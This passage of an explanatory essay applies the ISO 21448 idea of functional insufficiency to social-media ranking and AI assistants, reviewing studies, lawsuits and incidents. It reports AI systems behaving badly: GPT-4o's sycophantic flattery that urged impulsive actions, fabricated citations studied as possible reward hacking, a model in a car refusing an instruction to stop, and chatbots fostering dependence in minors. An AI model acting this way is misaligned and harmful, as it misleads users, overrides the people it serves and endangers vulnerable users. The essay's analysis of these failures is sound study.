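Ranking by stated preferences instead of engagement would therefore correct one omission but might leave another, since people may be content to read insults about their opponents. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, the simulated feed had much less hostility and no more content from the user's own side. They had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, and the engagement ranking had picked half of them, so a real platform might find more civil posts from the other side. The participants were also younger and more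 often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, surveyed 715 X users on 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism, and compared those values with the users' feeds. According to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), they found that the ranked feed was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that agreed with them. Bonk (2026), in *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, reports that the effect was stronger for Democrats.

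Part of this gap would probably appear with any algorithm that adds posts from strangers, because people tend to follow accounts they agree with. But Epstein and colleagues also found that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, which suggests that the algorithm's objective contributes too. Stanford HAI also says that the feed drifts further from what people care about as the algorithm gets better at interpreting their behaviour. The worked example shows how that could happen. However, this claim is still an inference, because the study, as Stanford HAI describes it, compares two feeds rather than more and less accurate versions of the same algorithm.

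Scoring posts one at a time cannot capture some preferences. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults distinguished between posts that draw engagement and posts an ideal feed should prioritise, and they judged the feed as a whole, for example by its balance of perspectives. X's software penalises posts that are too similar to each other, which can increase variety but does not ensure that balance. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a tool that reorders a feed by values the user chooses. The new order had no correlation with the engagement order, which suggests that engagement is a poor guide to those values.

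### Whether hostile posts change people

Hostile posts in a feed do not necessarily make people angrier in the long run. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of such posts in an experiment that *Science* published in 2025. In the summer before the 2024 US presidential election, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that could reorder their X feeds as they loaded.

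A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitude, such as distrust of the other side or opposition to bipartisanship. It classed a post as hostile if the post expressed at least four. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next seven days, it moved hostile posts down for some participants and inserted extra ones for others. Control groups kept their normal feeds.

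Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues compare each difference to about three years of change in US partisan animosity. Anger while using the feed also fell by about 5 points out of 100 among those who saw fewer hostile posts and rose by about 5 among those who saw more, but there was no significant effect on emotions in the survey after the experiment.

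The direction of these effects is better established than their size. One group saw 91% fewer hostile posts and the other 23% more, yet their feelings changed by about the same amount. The confidence intervals were wide, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a larger effect from a larger change in exposure. Participants answered the final survey the day after the experiment ended, so the experiment did not measure how long the change lasted.

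Piccardi and colleagues found that showing people fewer hostile posts had no statistically significant effect on engagement, and they infer that any loss to the platform would be small. But people who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group, a drop of about a sixth. The difference could be due to chance, but a company that depends on engagement would want a larger study before relying on the null result.

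One exploratory finding complicates the example of the quarrelsome post. Hostile political posts did not attract more engagement than moderate ones, though political posts attracted more than other posts. About a third of the political posts in these feeds were hostile, so engagement ranking may spread hostility partly by promoting political posts. If Milli and colleagues are right, that cannot be the whole explanation, because the political tweets that Twitter's algorithm selected in 2023 were angrier than those in the chronological feed.

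### Switching the ranking on and off

Whereas the extension tested an algorithm that researchers had designed, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026) examined X's own. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 US users to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023. Before the experiment, 76% had used the ranked feed, which is the default, and the rest had used the chronological one. The experiment could therefore measure the effects of switching the ranking on as well as off.

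| Outcome, in standard deviations | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.140 | −0.055 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.111 | 0.035 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.083 | 0.000 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes on the war in Ukraine | 0.123 | 0.007 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | −0.004 | 0.002 |

Switching the ranking on had statistically significant effects in every row except the last, while switching it off had no statistically significant effects. A small sample does not explain the lack of significant effects from switching it off, since that comparison covered about 3,760 people and the other only about 1,200.

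Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people followed. The ranked feed showed about 20% more conservative posts, 3% more liberal posts and 58% fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological feed. People who started using the ranked feed were more likely to follow conservative political activists. They would keep seeing those accounts after returning to a chronological feed, so switching the ranking off would not undo its effect.

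This explanation is plausible, but the two columns contain different kinds of users, since those who began on the chronological feed had actively chosen it. Gauthier and colleagues still found the asymmetry after adjusting for age, education and other known differences, but they acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could contribute.

A user might reasonably object that choosing a convenient way to read posts also shifted their politics, without their asking for it and probably without their noticing. A shift towards one party's positions is not in itself a harm, since people often change their minds for good reasons.

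### The election studies of 2020

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, on an experiment that replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for some users. The change substantially altered the political content of their feeds, and they used the platforms less. But Guess and colleagues, who published the results in 2023, found no measurable effect on polarisation or political attitudes between two weeks and three months later. Related experiments on posts from like-minded sources and on reshared posts also found no effect on attitudes.

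The simplest explanation is that ranking has little influence on politics, at least on those platforms, and that people mostly get the content they would have chosen anyway. Researchers who had expected an effect have offered other explanations. Gauthier and colleagues argue that the Meta study only switched the ranking off, after years of it influencing whom people followed. Their own experiment on X also found no effect from switching the ranking off, but it did find one from switching it on.

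Persistence can explain the results for political opinions but not for polarisation. On X, switching the ranking on had no measurable effect on hostility between the parties either, so there was no measurable effect to persist after it was switched off. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that such attitudes are too rigid to change in a few weeks. Piccardi and colleagues changed them in one week, but they targeted only hostile posts. A whole ranking algorithm changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. X's algorithm added posts from political activists but also 21% more posts from entertainment accounts.

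Milli and colleagues raise another possibility that no experiment of this kind can test. If ranking promotes angry posts, people who want attention learn to write them. Those posts also appear in chronological feeds, so a user who switches the ranking off still reads them. To measure this effect, researchers would have to change the ranking for a whole community, including the people who post.

There is some evidence that social media has political effects that experiments that switch people's feeds do not reveal. In a 2018 experiment cited by Gauthier and colleagues, people who deactivated Facebook became less polarised. But deactivation removes friends, groups and advertising as well as the ranking, so the experiment does not show that the ranking was the cause.

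The Meta studies are good evidence that giving individual users a chronological feed will not reduce polarisation within a few months. They are weaker evidence that the objective does no harm, since removing a cause does not always reverse its effect. Engineers may find it more useful to note that a chronological feed is a crude remedy, because it removes the ranking altogether without adding the missing requirement.

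### Compulsive use by minors

A formula that rewards time and activity does not account for whether a user wants to stop. This causes compulsive use only if the design makes people use the product more, the extra use is against their own wishes, and it damages their health or their lives.

The first step has experimental support. In the study by Gauthier and colleagues, 82% of those who moved to the ranked feed used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The effect is modest, and people may use a product more because they like it better.

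In a randomised experiment published in 2022, the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song paid smartphone users to cut their social media use for a while. These people continued to use it less afterwards, which suggests that social media use is habitual. Participants who could limit their own future use chose to do so. The economists estimated that self-control problems accounted for 31% of social media use. This estimate depends on their economic model, but the participants' behaviour is hard to explain if they were already using their phones exactly as much as they wished.

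Evidence on whether ranking harms well-being is mixed. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect of X's ranking on well-being in participants whose average age was about 50. The economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin studied younger people by comparing US colleges that got Facebook at different times in its first years. They found that students' mental health worsened after Facebook arrived. But most of these colleges got Facebook before it introduced its news feed in September 2006, so a ranking formula is very unlikely to have caused this. The economists thought a more likely cause was that students compared themselves unfavourably with others.

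None of these studies tested minors, and those by Milli and colleagues and Piccardi and colleagues admitted only adults. Surveys can find that teenagers who use social media heavily are unhappier, but this may be partly because unhappy teenagers use their phones more. It is reasonable to suspect that children, who have less self-control, are more vulnerable to a design that adults already struggle with. However, this is an extrapolation from adults, and it does not establish which feature of the design harms children or how many children it harms.

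### Design on trial

In 2026 a Los Angeles jury held Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for damage to a young woman's mental health. By her account, her addiction to social media began in childhood. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* puts the verdict at $6 million. Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the jury found Meta designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being.

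Meta and YouTube asked the judge to overturn the verdict, but the judge refused in June (So, 2026, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*). Meta appealed in July, and YouTube followed within days (ABC News, 2026, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*).

Treating the design as the source of harm has a legal advantage, because Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, while a design claim concerns what the company itself built. Such a claim also resembles the design-defect claim against a car with too narrow a radar. For a feed, the reasonable alternative design might be one that ends or is harder to open at night.

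The effects of a feed's design are difficult to separate completely from those of its content. An experiment by Piccardi and colleagues changed how people felt by repositioning posts that were mostly already in their feeds, which suggests that arrangement can have an effect of its own. But a company can argue that any harm came from the posts, because nobody would keep scrolling through an endless feed of dull ones.

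A civil jury decides whether a claim about a particular person is more likely true than not, using evidence that can include that person's history and the company's internal documents. Its verdict can be sound even while researchers remain unsure how such designs affect the average teenager. Because the verdict concerns one person, it does not establish how often such designs cause harm. A higher court may still overturn it.

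### Whose intention counts

If Meta did design its platforms to hook young users, then hooking them was the intended function, and the software performed it. What the company specified would match what it wanted. ISO 21448 equates the intended function with the specified one, so it is of little use in such a case. This seldom matters with cars, because the manufacturer and the passenger both want to avoid a crash. But a free social network earns its money from advertisers, and its interests can routinely diverge from those of its users.

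If only the operator's intention counted, a profitable harm would never be an insufficiency, and the category would be useless for recommender systems. The users' intention is a better guide, but it is unstable, since the same person may want an argument in the evening and regret it in the morning. Milli and colleagues' simulated feed also shows that giving people what they ask for can be unfair to those they disagree with.

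The standard's definition of a functional insufficiency offers a way to avoid this problem, because it depends on hazardous behaviour rather than motives, and society judges which risks are unreasonable. A carmaker could not defend a car that drives past stopped school buses by saying it had intended this. Applying the definition to feeds requires someone other than the operator to decide which harms count and how much of each is tolerable. The EU's Digital Services Act takes a step in that direction by requiring the largest platforms to assess the risks of their own systems.

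Motives still matter in choosing a remedy. According to Mick, X raised its penalty for an expected "not interested" from 43.2 to 55.72 points between August and December 2026, while the value of a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708. Measured in likes, the penalty fell slightly, from about 86 to 79. X also began to label posts written to attract replies, and under its code, such posts earn nothing for predicted replies. Mick could not confirm that this scoring change was active. If it is, X has decided that its formula rewarded some engagement it did not want, which makes the earlier formula insufficient by the company's own standard.

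The increase in conservative posts on X is harder to interpret. It may be a by-product of maximising engagement, and Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, under different owners. They also note that an algorithm's effects can depend on its owner's preferences. An outsider who sees only the feed cannot tell whether the increase is deliberate. This matters because engineers can correct a by-product once they know about it, but a deliberate policy will continue until the owner has a reason to change it.

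## AI assistants

Users of an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude can type what they want, whereas a recommender system has to infer it from clicks. The interests of company and user also conflict less often, because both usually want the answer to be right. Assistants can still cause harm when no part is faulty and nobody intends it. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) sorted Reddit discussions of seven chatbots by the type of risk that users described. Unreliable performance, which includes false answers, came up most often.

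### Why language models guess

An assistant runs on a language model, which a company trains in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the words in a very large collection of text. In post-training, the company adjusts the model to follow instructions and answer questions, largely by rewarding some answers over others. Both stages contribute to "hallucinations", which are plausible, confidently worded falsehoods in a model's output. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading model three times for Kalai's birthday, instructing it to answer only if it knew. The model gave a different wrong date each time.

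Some errors would follow from pretraining even if every sentence in the text were true. Kalai and colleagues prove this by linking two tasks: producing statements, and judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do the judging, because it assigns a probability to every statement, and one can count those above a certain threshold as valid. A model that judges badly must also produce errors:

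error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − V/E − δ

The misjudgement rate applies to a test set in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. V and E are the numbers of valid and erroneous answers to a question. The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text. Ordinary pretraining keeps this mismatch small. A question about a birthday has 364 erroneous answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". If a model misjudges 10% of statements about birthdays and δ is zero, at least 19% of its answers will be false.

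Language models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn, but arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate on such facts after pretraining is roughly at least the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. Facts that appear once indicate how much the text leaves out, just as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once has probably missed many others. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) derived an earlier version of this result that did not allow for the answer "I don't know".

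The minimum applies only to the model as it leaves pretraining. Post-training could teach it to admit ignorance, but models still guess, which Kalai and colleagues blame on how tests are graded. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. Nine of the ten widely used tests they checked worked this way, and the tenth gave only partial credit for abstaining. Developers compete on such tests, which gives them a reason to build models that guess.

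Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers, and setting the penalty to match. For a threshold t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 (the paper's text prints 2, but its formula gives 3). A model that knows how sure it is can then expect these scores:

| Model's choice | Right-or-wrong grading | Penalty of 3 for a wrong answer |
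|---|---|---|
| Answers when 60% sure | 0.6 | 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 |
| Answers when 75% sure | 0.75 | 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 |
| Answers when 90% sure | 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 |
| Abstains | 0 | 0 |

Under right-or-wrong grading, a model that is only 1% sure of an answer still scores better on average by giving it than by abstaining. If there is a large enough penalty for wrong answers, a model that is 60% sure should abstain.

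How a test is graded can reverse the ranking of two models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a general-audience summary of the research, compares two of the company's models on a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. Counting only right answers puts o4-mini slightly ahead. Deducting a point for each wrong answer puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead, with −4 per hundred questions against −51 for o4-mini.

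More elaborate grading does not necessarily help, because many developers use another AI model as the grader. In one test in *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), such a grader used a generic list of criteria to score pairs of medical answers, one correct and one hallucinated. In pairs of medium difficulty, it scored the hallucinated answer higher 22% of the time and scored both equally 23% of the time. Training a model on those scores would often reward it for inventing things.

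### Error rates in 2026

Hallucination has become less common but has not gone away. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. When the test launched in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, gets 79% right and about 12% wrong, for a net score of 67. It declines or only partly answers the other 9%. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so progress is probably greater than these figures suggest.

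Everyday questions are easier, and an assistant can look things up. In 2025 OpenAI checked replies from real ChatGPT conversations with web browsing on and found at least one major false claim in 20.6% of replies from GPT-4o and 4.8% of those from the newer gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor in the kind of conversation that users had flagged as wrong. But even a rate of a few per cent means many false answers in a service with hundreds of millions of users.

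### A limit, an omission or a goal

When a model hallucinates, it lacks a fact and answers anyway. The lack of knowledge is a performance insufficiency, but it does little harm if the model admits it. The guess is mainly an insufficiency of specification, because the tests and rewards that shaped the model did not penalize wrong answers. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, admitting uncertainty is already preferable to giving confident information that may be false. But, as with Waymo and the school buses, a general rule does not make the specification sufficient when the detailed requirements that engineers train and test against omit the penalty.

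Someone who attributes wrong answers to poor performance can reply that a model has to detect that it lacks an answer before it can abstain. Claude Fable 5.2 answers more questions correctly than any other model on the test, yet it gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining on over half of the rest. If asking a model to abstain were enough, a leading company would presumably have done so by now.

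The same test provides evidence against this view. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 give a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions they do not get right, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, to only 8%. These figures show that a model does not have to be large to abstain, but they do not prove good judgement, because a model can achieve a low rate by declining too often. Kalai and colleagues also reproduce OpenAI data showing that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely after pretraining but less closely after reinforcement learning. Post-training seems to have weakened a signal that the model could have used to decide when to abstain.

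The best case for calling confident errors misalignment comes from fake citations. If training rewards answers that look well sourced, a model may learn the unintended goal of making its answers look well sourced. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions to twelve versions of openly available models, some straight from pretraining and others after post-training. Post-training raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations sharply raised the rate in the post-trained models but not in the others. Asking for longer answers did not have the same effect.

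Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven". Naboulsi predicted before the experiment that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, but it did not. A model that was only following the instruction to supply citations might also behave this way. Showing that the reward is the cause would require changing it during training and checking whether fabrication changes too. Until then, the missing penalty explains most guesses without the assumption that the model has a goal.

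### Good information and bad decisions

People who use an AI model may be no better off even when the model can answer correctly. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Medicine* in February, found this in a randomised experiment. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as one in which a student suddenly gets a very severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

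Bean and colleagues then asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine themselves in these scenarios, choose a course of action and name the conditions they had considered. Some used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they normally would at home, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge.

The models did well at naming conditions when they received the whole scenario directly. Much of that ability was lost once a person was involved:

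| At least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% |

The control group did better, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The models alone were right about the course of action in 56.3% of cases on average. Their users were right in fewer than 44.2%, which was not significantly different from the control group's result.

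The drop between the first two rows of the table comes partly from what participants left out. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that the first message in 16 of them contained only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant added more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

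Accuracy dropped further in the participants' final answers, which sometimes left out a relevant condition that a model had mentioned. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of the suggestions were correct. Participants had to choose among them without medical training, and the conditions they listed were correct only slightly more often (38.7%).

Companies released all three models in spring 2024, so the percentages do not describe the assistants of December 2026. A newer model may ask better questions and suggest fewer wrong conditions. Higher test scores would not show this, because Bean and colleagues found that the models' scores on medical exam questions were largely uncorrelated with how their users did. Simulated patients did better than the real participants, and their results only weakly predicted the participants' results. Finding out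 how much has changed would take another trial with real users. The participants were also playing patients, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully or be too ill to describe it well.

The medical conditions missed in conversation mainly reflect an insufficiency of specification. Developers had built and tested the models to answer medical questions, but the participants needed help with a decision. One missing requirement is that the models ask about symptoms that would distinguish an emergency from a minor illness before suggesting anything. The triggering condition is an incomplete description of symptoms, which is not misuse because a layperson cannot know which details matter.

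There is a good argument for blaming the models' performance rather than their specification. Doctors train for years to draw out a patient's history, and a written requirement to do so would not give a model the skill. For the choice of action, this argument is stronger than the one for specification, because the models chose wrongly in over 40% of cases even when given the whole scenario. A requirement to ask questions would not have prevented those errors.

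### Trusting the answer too much

A user who follows wrong advice without checking it is indirectly misusing the assistant, like the driver who falls asleep in a car that steers badly. Designers have to guard against such misuse when it is foreseeable. Over-reliance has been foreseeable at least since 2023, when a court fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting research that contained invented cases. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* reports that the lawyers believed the cases were real. Bean and colleagues also found under-reliance, with many participants leaving out a correct suggestion.

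Most assistants carry a warning that they can make mistakes. Car manuals similarly tell drivers to stay alert, but drivers do not always comply, so carmakers add a camera. An assistant could warn the user when an answer is doubtful. Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced over-reliance on a model's answers.

Right-or-wrong grading discourages hedging, so it both contributes to the false answer and removes the phrase that might have prompted the user to check it. As with the highway assistant in low sun, the two failures are linked, because users are least likely to check the errors that sound most certain.

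### Flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic: it agreed with users and praised them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI said that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

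OpenAI described a problem similar to the one with ranking formulas. It said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Combined with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. A thumbs-up records that someone liked a reply at the time, and people tend to like agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) had already found that people sometimes prefer a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

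The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy, and it released the update. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and said it would treat such problems as grounds for blocking a release.

Experiments suggest that flattery affects people's judgement. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) reports that eleven models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. It also describes two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant. Participants who got sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship.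 They also rated the replies higher and were more inclined to use the assistant again.

*Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye et al., 2025) found a similar pattern in political discussions. Participants who talked to a sycophantic chatbot became more extreme and more certain in their views, yet regarded it as unbiased. Both sets of experiments measured attitudes and intentions soon after a conversation, so they do not establish how long the effects last or whether they change what people do. They do show that users prefer the version that worsens their judgement, so a company cannot leave the problem to its customers.

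OpenAI had already written in its Model Spec that models should not be sycophantic. The case for calling sycophancy misalignment is therefore stronger than it is for hallucination, because training still pushed the model towards seeking approval, which its developers did not intend. The label is also useful in practice, because developers who add a test for praise also need to check whether the model has learned to please users in another way, such as leaving out bad news.

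Even so, the update also involved an insufficiency of specification. The developers chose a reward that did not distinguish helpful replies from pleasing ones, and their release criteria did not cover the behaviour that later led them to withdraw the update. They could correct both without determining whether the model was pursuing a goal. A performance insufficiency is the least convincing explanation, because a more capable model would presumably be better at pleasing people.

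### Long conversations

An assistant can respond well to a distressed person at first and badly several hundred messages later. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training could degrade as a conversation got longer. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

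This is a performance insufficiency, because the requirement existed and the model stopped meeting it in long conversations. The case for calling it a specification insufficiency is that developers had mostly written and tested their requirements for single replies. A model could meet all of those requirements and still foster dependence over several weeks of conversation.

OpenAI has since changed its tests. The system card for GPT-6 Astra describes simulated users who hold extended conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, and the tests score every reply, not only the last. OpenAI has also trained Astra not to engage in romantic role-play with users it believes are under 18, and not to encourage exclusive or dependent relationships with users of any age. Astra did better than its predecessor on all of these tests. OpenAI wrote the tests and chose difficult cases,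 so the scores do not show how often such failures occur in ordinary use. Bean and colleagues' results are another reason for caution about simulated users.

It is hard to tell whether assistants make people dependent or whether people who are already lonely use them more. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks and found that those who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but not the amount of use, so this result does not show which caused which.

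### Children and design claims

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed or endangered children, and assigns each a main type of failure. It attributes 146 incidents (11%) to over-reliance or misleading human-like design, 47 to hallucination and 228 to malicious use. Of the 146, 49 involved psychological harm.

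Two researchers coded the incidents separately before agreeing on a final label. On a sample of 150, their agreement on the type of failure was 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which by convention supports only tentative conclusions. The collection also depends on what people report, and news outlets cover fake nude images of a classmate but usually not a child's growing attachment to a chatbot. The 11% attributed to human-like design is therefore a share of reported incidents, and its true share of harm could be much larger.

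One case is the death of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida who killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversation with a character on Character.AI, a companion chatbot service. Jiao and colleagues class the main failure as over-reliance or misleading human-like design. They add that the service offered emotionally intimate role-play to a minor and did not direct him to crisis support when he showed signs of self-harm. They coded the harm as loss of life, so the case is not among the 49 with psychological harm.

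Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024. In May 2025 federal judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. Character.AI went bankrupt in October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Bankruptcy generally pauses lawsuits against a company.

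Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, killed himself in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's dependence and discussed suicide with him, and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but nothing interrupted the conversations. If this is true, the system detected the danger but had no adequate response to it, like the Waymo that recognised flood water and drove on. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides.

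In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied causing Raine's death. It argued that he had misused ChatGPT by bypassing its safety measures, that OpenAI's terms barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. An engineer following ISO 21448 would ask whether OpenAI could have foreseen this use. It is easy to foresee that a teenager will ignore terms of service, and Garcia's lawsuit had drawn attention to the danger of attachment six months before Raine died. Foreseeability does not establish what caused his death, which is for a court to decide.

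Users' attachment is hardest to classify in companion apps, because their makers may intend it. If Character.AI wanted users to form a bond with its characters, the software did what its designers specified. But a specification for a minors' companion is inadequate if it doesn't require a response to signs of self-harm, whatever the makers wanted, just as the specification for a feed built to hook its users is inadequate. The chatbot could reasonably be called misaligned if it fostered dependence against its developers' wishes, or if the term covers conflict with the interests of society.

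### A product for every purpose

Every driving system has an operational design domain, such as motorways in dry weather, but a general-purpose assistant has nothing comparable. Its makers offer it for almost any subject, and they cannot see most of the conditions that determine whether an answer is dangerous. The same question about the safe dose of a painkiller, word for word, may come from a nurse, a worried parent or someone who intends to take too much.

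A company also cannot set the boundary by task difficulty. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues described the abilities of leading systems as "jagged" because the systems could answer expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in a picture. Models have improved since, but a user still cannot assume that a system that can do a hard task can do an easier one. In driving, by contrast, a camera generally works less well in heavier rain.

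Terms of service set some limits, such as a minimum age, but limits that the product does not enforce are closer to warnings. Companies have started to enforce a few. In November 2025, Character.AI ended open-ended chats for users under 18, which narrowed its domain much as Waymo did when it left the freeways. OpenAI predicts which users are under 18 and applies stricter rules to them. Both measures limit who may use the assistant and how, but leave the range of subjects open.

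The concept of functional insufficiency is less useful without a domain. Engineers can sample the motorways in a car's domain and estimate how often a triggering condition occurs. Nobody can list all the conversations an assistant might have and sample from them, so a low error rate in testing is weak evidence of how it will handle an unusual request. A company that never stated the intended conditions also cannot argue that an accident happened outside them.

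Because so few limits are written down, it is more important for anyone who alleges an insufficiency to name the triggering condition and a requirement the system could have met. The long-conversation failure meets this standard, but the complaint that an assistant "should have known better" does not.

The concept works better when a model has a specific job. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, tested four general-purpose models in open-source software that turns a driver's spoken commands into vehicle controls. One model refused an instruction to stop, and some took many seconds to respond. Either problem would be an annoyance in a chat window, but both are hazards in a moving car, and an engineer can write a requirement against each.

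But that engineer may be unable to meet the requirement. Feakins and colleagues point out that the company that adapts a model for a car usually has no control over the model's training data and little access to its workings. The model's developer could change how it behaves but did not build it for cars. The carmaker can choose another model, add a monitor that overrides a refusal, or keep language models away from the steering and brakes.

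## Finding and reducing functional insufficiencies

Engineers cannot list every situation a car will encounter. ISO 21448 therefore sorts scenarios by whether the engineers know about them and whether the car behaves hazardously in them, which gives four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: the car follows another on a straight road | Area 2: a slower car on a bend is outside the radar's beam |
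| Unknown | Area 4: an odd trailer that nobody has tested, but the car detects it | Area 3: an odd trailer that nobody has tested, and the car misses it |

Engineers aim to shrink both hazardous areas until the remaining risk is tolerable. They shrink Area 2 by changing the car so that it handles a scenario safely or avoids it. They have to discover a scenario in Area 3 before they can fix it, and discovering it moves it to Area 2, so a successful month of testing can lengthen the list of known hazards. A new release can also make a safe scenario hazardous, as Waymo's August 2025 release did with some stops for school buses.

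### The engineering loop

Engineers specify the function, identify its hazards and set acceptance criteria. They then look for insufficiencies and triggering conditions, modify the system, test it and monitor it in use. They use whatever they learn to revise the specification, then repeat the process.

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) went through most of this loop and published the work in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. SMIRK is an emergency braking system for avoiding collisions with pedestrians, and it exists only in a driving simulator. Its radar detects objects, and a neural network determines whether the camera image shows a pedestrian.

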